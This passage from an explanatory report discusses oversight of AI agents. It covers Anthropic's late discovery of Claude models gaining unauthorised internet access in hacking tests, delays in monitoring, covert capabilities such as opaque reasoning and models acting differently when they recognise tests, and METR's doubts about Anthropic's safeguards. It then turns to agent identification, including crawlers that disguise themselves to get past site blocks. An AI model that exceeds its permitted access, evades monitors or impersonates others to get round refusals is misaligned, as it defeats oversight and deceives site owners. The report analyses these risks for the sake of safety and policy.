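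Unread records can cause an even longer delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it.

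Stealth had little to do with this delay of about seven months. The model had no obvious reason to hide, and Anthropic had its transcript. An agent that hid its actions perfectly might have gone unnoticed for only a little longer. Stealth therefore adds least to the risk where nobody is looking, and it matters more as organisations improve their monitoring, adding most where an agent would otherwise be caught within minutes.

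The seven-month delay meant that Anthropic couldn't tell the affected organisation about the intrusion until long afterwards. It probably didn't prolong the intrusion, since a test run ends whether or not anyone reads the transcript. For an agent in continuous use, the same delay could have allowed much more harm.

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. People could not have found them by reading all 9.2 million transcripts.

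This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that noise protects nobody. Software can read far more than people can, and OpenAI's monitor flagged its agent within 15 minutes. Anthropic's search also reduces the worry about biased samples, because the company looked through stored records rather than waiting for an alarm. But the search could find only what the transcripts contained. Rein argues that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted, since the suspected agent produces much of their content and might try to mislead readers.

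Anthropic has since extended its "offline" monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens, to most of its other internal uses of advanced agents. This should shorten delays like the one in January, but it can't stop an irreversible action that takes a few minutes. Stopping that would require a control that blocks the action beforehand.

### Anthropic's assessment and METR's doubts

AI companies also study stealth when they assess whether a model could act against its developer without the developer noticing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) assesses "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the model's relevant capabilities. A model capable of opaque reasoning could work out a plan without writing it down where a monitor can read it. These skills differ from avoiding detection on a network. A model might keep a secret well in conversation and still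 set off dozens of alerts when it looks for a way into a server, so a low score on one kind of test is weak evidence about performance on the other.

Anthropic's case for safety in its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is the first of eight claims behind the report's section on misalignment. Others are that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic publishes these reports in connection with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks.

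Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour generally. It also acknowledges that it may have underestimated its models' ability to act covertly, that this ability might increase suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognised a test could behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

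The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The August estimate covers the period up to 15 July.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers this part of the report. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the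 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so their doubts about the monitoring come from the company's own examples rather than from a test of how quickly the monitoring catches an agent. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during that process.

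In terms of the earlier formula, METR's agreement depends on a low rate of harm rather than a short detection delay, so the reassurance is temporary. If a later model could do ten times as much harm in an hour, the monitoring would have to stop it in a tenth of the time to keep the total harm the same, and METR already doubted the monitoring.

Another METR review suggests that limited capabilities may not provide reassurance for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. That threshold concerns AI's ability to speed up AI research, not its ability to hide, but faster research could give a company less time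 to improve its monitoring before it has to watch a more capable model.

Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions about the level of risk but disagreed about how well the evidence supports them. Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no established methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, outsiders can't check the claim "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" unless the company also publishes what it counts as strong, how hard its testers tried to elicit the behaviour and how often its monitors missed it.

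## When should an agent identify itself, and when may it be discreet?

A website's owner may reasonably want to know who is visiting, but a patient, a journalist or a company may have equally good reason to hide what they are looking for from the owner. During the Vietnam War, the US military developed a method for protecting that kind of secret.

### Operational security

Between January and September 1966, the United States lost 228 aircraft on missions against North Vietnam. Officials in Washington wanted to know whether the enemy had warning of the raids. It did, according to *Purple Dragon* (1993), a declassified NSA history that the website Station HYPO quotes. *The National OPSEC Program*, an article in an NSA journal, explains that the US commander in the Pacific set up a small team, code-named Purple Dragon, to find out how the enemy was getting its information.

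The team looked for spies and found none, according to flyingpenguin's *Hacker History of OPSEC*. The enemy could anticipate raids just by watching and counting. Refuelling aircraft took off hours before a raid and circled in predictable places, the raids kept to a routine schedule, and anyone listening to the radio warnings meant for friendly aircraft could learn where the target was.

The team named its method operations security. People now often call it operational security, or OPSEC, and it means finding and reducing what one's observable actions reveal to others. *Origin of OPSEC*, a page from the US Energy Department, argues that OPSEC suits an administrative or research project as well as a combat operation. A 1988 presidential directive set out five steps, which also work for an AI agent. Suppose a manufacturer secretly plans to buy a smaller company that makes hospital pumps, and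 asks an agent to research that company.

1. Identify the critical information. Here it is the pump maker's name and the timing of the bid. Everyone already knows that the manufacturer follows its own industry.
2. Analyse the threats, meaning the people who would profit from the secret and could obtain it. The pump maker could ask for a higher price, and it can read its own web log. A rival bidder would profit too, but sees nothing unless a search or data company leaks.
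3. Analyse the vulnerabilities. If the agent reads every page of the pump maker's website from the manufacturer's own network address, the log shows both who is interested and how much.
4. Assess the risk. If there is a 2% chance that the pump maker works out the plan and raises its price by $50 million, the expected cost is $1 million.
5. Apply countermeasures that cost less than they save. The manufacturer could start with documents it already holds, use a database whose supplier promises to keep searches confidential, or research all ten pump makers in equal depth. If this costs $30,000 and halves the chance of discovery, it saves $500,000 on average.

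The figures are invented, but experiments with research agents suggest that decoy searches reduce such leaks without stopping them. None of these countermeasures requires the agent to pose as someone else or enter a site that has refused it. The five steps don't rule out either, and a burglar could follow them too. To decide where discretion should stop, we have to consider what the website's owner is entitled to know.

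### Names and requests

The name in a User-Agent header is easy to forge. PPC Land reports that the security company HUMAN found many requests naming ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots that came from outside those companies' infrastructure. Published lists of network addresses help to check an agent's identity, but an agent on rented cloud servers may share its addresses with the cloud company's other customers.

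A site's owner can use a text file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, but the file doesn't stop a program from fetching them. Search Engine World gave 12 AI assistants the address of a page that robots.txt disallowed. Nine opened it, all except ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. It ran only one round of tests, by hand, on one site, so the results are weak evidence of how often each assistant complies.

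### How a signed request works

Cryptographic signatures make an agent's name much harder to forge. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it in detail. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Signing and checking usually take five steps.

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can only check them, and the developer publishes it at a fixed address on its own website.
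2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. It contains at least the name of the site, the times when the signature begins and expires, and a code that identifies the key. It should also contain the web address of the developer's public keys and a random number that the software uses only once.
3. The software signs this text with the private key. It sends the signature in a header, along with other headers that list what the signature covers and where to find the public key.
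4. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the site's behalf.
5. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone has altered a signed part or used a different private key. The site can also reject an expired signature or a random number that it has seen before.

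A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a private key matching one of the public keys at that address. If the address belongs to OpenAI, an impostor can't produce the signature without one of OpenAI's private keys. The site can also recognise the same developer later, even if the agent arrives from a different network.

Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It establishes only who controls the published keys, not who operates the agent. A developer with a bad reputation can abandon one web address and start again at another.

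Signatures also have technical limits. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature for other pages on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that developers also sign the page address. If someone steals a private key, the developer can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites with a stored copy of the list will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

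They also warn that a missing signature is no evidence about the visitor, including whether it is a person or a bot. That is nearly true while few agents sign. If 5% of agents sign their requests and people never do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by 0.95. If 95% of agents signed, the multiplier would be 0.05. Most unsigned visitors would then be people, and a larger share of the unsigned agents would have something to hide. Sites would have more reason to turn away every unsigned agent they recognised, including harmless ones whose developers couldn't manage signing keys.

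### Who signs, and who says so?

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, approved a working group on 23 October 2025, according to the group's history in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group aimed to submit its main specifications by April 2026, but in August the protocol was still an individual draft by Meunier and Major.

Companies have started using it anyway. Amazon, Akamai, Cloudflare and OpenAI are among those backing it, according to the marketing agency TechWyse. Google is signing some traffic as an experiment, and recommends that sites keep checking network addresses and names as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. The security company DataDome noticed the change and found that few of the requests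 carried a signature.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best survey of agents more broadly. It covers what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025.

| What the developer's public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about robots.txt, tests for humans or methods of web access | 16 |
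| A stable name and network addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| A name like Chrome's, and a home or local network address | 6 |
| A statement that the developer's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents do not disclose their nature by default. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they counted missing documentation, and some agents may identify themselves without anyone having documented it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* states that they ran no experiments and that only four of the 30 agents' developers replied with substantive comments.

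An agent that uses Chrome's name isn't always disguising itself. If it controls the user's own copy of Chrome, it will send that name unless someone changes it, and Meunier and Major note that a site may not display properly for software with an unfamiliar name. Browser Use is a clearer case of disguise, since its developer advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

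Researchers have recognised several undeclared agents from their connections and behaviour, so Staufer goes too far in arguing, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that websites can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. But few small websites have the equipment or staff to identify agents this way.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

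In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions using web pages, of disguising its visits. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes complaints from customers that Perplexity could still get their content after they had blocked both of its declared bots, in robots.txt and with network rules.

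Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared bot, another bot visited from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared bot made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

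Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt restriction with a block page, ChatGPT stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place.

Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer called the accusation a "sales pitch". He said Cloudflare's screenshots showed that "no content was accessed" and that the bot "isn't even ours", CyberScoop reports in *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. Perplexity later argued that Cloudflare had probably confused it with BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to PC Gamer.

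If that is right, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that questions to Perplexity led to visits to the new sites, because hardly anyone else knew the sites existed. It is weaker evidence about millions of requests elsewhere, because Cloudflare identified those by a fingerprint that customers who rent the same browser may well share. Both companies could be partly right. Perplexity might have reached the test sites through a rented browser, while most of the traffic with that fingerprint came from others.

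Both companies also had money at stake. Cloudflare had announced a month earlier that its customers could block AI crawlers or charge them, and Perplexity needs web pages to answer questions.

According to Goodwin's *AI search fight*, Perplexity also argued that it fetches pages when a user asks a question, as a browser or an email program does, and so shouldn't have to follow rules written for crawlers. This argument doesn't depend on whose bot it was, and it is reasonable when applied to robots.txt. A person's browser doesn't consult the file, and a person who asks an assistant to read one page isn't copying the whole site.

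It is a poor defence of what Cloudflare alleged, because the customers had also blocked Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity itself gives to visits made for users. An agent that withholds its user's name is being discreet. If a site refuses the agent entry, it can argue or leave, but changing its own name to get in is deception, even if its errand is innocent.

The disagreement has spread to agents that act on a user's behalf. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Signatures would let an agent prove its identity, but they would not expose one that sent its requests unsigned.

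### Fetching a page without disclosing which one

An agent can sometimes identify itself fully and still keep its user's interests private. In *Private Information Retrieval* (1995), Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan asked whether someone can fetch an item from a database without the operator learning which item.

Suppose two servers hold identical copies of a database of bits, each either 0 or 1, and an agent needs bit 5. The agent tosses a coin for each position to make a random list, such as 1, 4 and 7. It sends this list to one server and sends the other server the same list with position 5 added, or removed if it was already there. Each server replies with whether the bits at its listed positions add up to an odd or an even number. If the replies match, bit 5 is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. Each list is random on its own, so neither server can work out which bit the agent retrieved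 unless the two share their lists.

This simple version saves no traffic, because each list takes as many bits to send as the database contains. Chor and colleagues found an arrangement in which the total traffic between the agent and two servers grows only as the cube root of *n*, which is 1,000 for a database of a billion bits.

If there is only one server, and the query must stay secret even from an operator with unlimited computing power, the agent provably can't do better than downloading the whole database. An exchange that reveals nothing about which bit the agent wants must be equally consistent with it wanting any of them, so it must contain enough information to recover all *n* bits. Later methods need much less traffic, but they rely on the operator being unable to solve certain hard mathematical problems. In their basic form, they also require the server to process the whole database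 for every query, because skipping a record would reveal that the agent didn't want it.

A public company register could offer such a service. The manufacturer's agent could then sign in under its own name and fetch the pump maker's accounts, and the register's operator would know that the manufacturer had looked something up but not which company. The operator could still charge for lookups or limit their number. But the method needs the operator's cooperation and a well-defined database, so it won't hide which pages an agent reads on an ordinary website.

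OpenAI introduced a more limited protection for ordinary browsing. A malicious page might trick an agent into opening a web address with the user's email address at the end, which the site's owner could read in the log. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how OpenAI's systems look up the exact web address in an index of public pages before an agent opens it automatically. A separate crawler compiled the index without access to users' conversations. The agent opens the address if it is in the index; otherwise, the system tells the agent to try something else or shows the user a warning.

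OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites, but many of these redirect visitors to other addresses, which an attacker could exploit. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might click through them without thinking. OpenAI says it has since applied the same mechanism to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches by its Deep Research agent.

The check makes it much harder to put new text in an address, but an agent can still disclose information by choosing which public address to open. A help page for Plus subscribers may well be in the index, so an agent could pass the check and still reveal its user's subscription plan by opening that page. A choice among six public pages can convey up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself.

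### Accountability without a name

The privacy of a signed request depends on how many people share the signing key. When a company such as OpenAI signs its agents' requests, the signature doesn't reveal which user is behind each one. The manufacturer would have less privacy if it ran its own agent with its own key, because the signature would put its name in the pump maker's log. Meunier and Major's rules forbid keys tied to one person but allow a key that represents a company.

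If one user of a shared agent abuses a website, the owner can block either the whole service or nobody. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that see only an intermediary acting for many people. One solution is a pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands for an account without naming its owner. In November 2026, Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a Hashed User ID now lets sites act against one account behind a shared agent. This goes further than the IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, which excludes authenticating an agent's user.

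A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. The privacy of a hashed identifier depends on what goes into it. If the provider hashes only an email address, every site receives the same code. Sites can then compare their logs, and anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A safer design would be

code = hash(provider's secret, account, site)

Each site would then receive a different code for the same person, and nobody without the secret could test a list of names.

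Such a code would let a site ban or limit one account, and notice when the same account probes it from dozens of network addresses. The site's owner could also send the code to the provider with a complaint, and the provider could look up the account without telling the owner whose it is. But a banned user might open another account, and the code doesn't show what the user intends. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to vouch for them.

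A lasting code also reduces privacy, because it lets a site link visits it might otherwise have treated as separate. In the experiment with invented personas, guesses about a person were more accurate when they drew on more of that person's sessions. Changing the code every month would limit the profile to a month, but any ban that relied on the code would also end within a month.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose giving sites less information. An agent's operator first registers with an organisation that both sides trust, called an anchor. The anchor checks that the operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company, and issues an endorsement. When the agent first visits a site, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The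 proof also includes a code specific to the site and the time period, so the agent can't use one endorsement to register there twice. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that allows a certain number of requests.

The site learns which anchor approved the agent, but can't tell from the credential which operator it is or whether it has visited before. So the site can limit each agent's requests, but can't ban a particular operator or audit what that operator's agents did. Rescorla and Barnes accept this in exchange for anonymity. They also warn that an operator could collect many credentials if registration is cheap, and that network addresses and fingerprints may still identify an agent. Their draft is at an early stage and has had no significant security analysis.

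| What the agent presents | What the site learns | Can the site ban one abusive user or operator? | Does it link visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature from a large provider | The provider | No, only the provider's agents as a whole | Only to the provider |
| That signature with a code for each account and site | The provider, and which visits share an account | Yes, until the user gets a new account or code | Yes, on that site |
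| An anonymous credential | The anchor that approved the operator | No, but it can limit requests | No |
| A signature from the user's own company | The company | Yes, until the company changes its web address | Yes, on every site |

Other schemes would give sites more information. Akamai, which carries web traffic as Cloudflare does, supports a protocol called KYA that is meant to prove who is behind an agent and why it is acting. A shop might find this useful before accepting an order. But if the manufacturer had to state its true purpose before reading the pump maker's website, it would reveal what it wants to protect.

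### What different visits call for

When an agent reads public pages, the site's strongest interests are to limit the load on its servers and to have someone to complain to. A signature from the agent's provider serves both interests without revealing the user, and an anonymous credential serves the first. Neither requires the agent to disclose what its user plans to do with the information.

People may also have good reasons for not wanting their agents to look like bots at all. Both drafts list giving bots different content as something sites may want to do. If a shop shows higher prices to declared agents, a journalist's agent that declares itself can't find out what ordinary customers pay. An anonymous credential wouldn't help, because the shop could still tell that the visitor was automated. None of the proposals removes this drawback of universal identification. But it doesn't justify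 entering a site after a refusal, because the journalist can usually check the prices in person.

An agent that buys something, files a form or changes a record should have to show more, because a mistake can harm both the user and the site. A bank may know that an agent belongs to OpenAI without knowing whether the customer approved a payment. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature and then whether the person's permission covers the exact action and is still valid. It also recommends limits that apply whether a person or an agent is acting, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, and a receipt that lets the customer challenge what happened. These limits are important because some agents will work inside the customer's own browser, where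 the bank may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.
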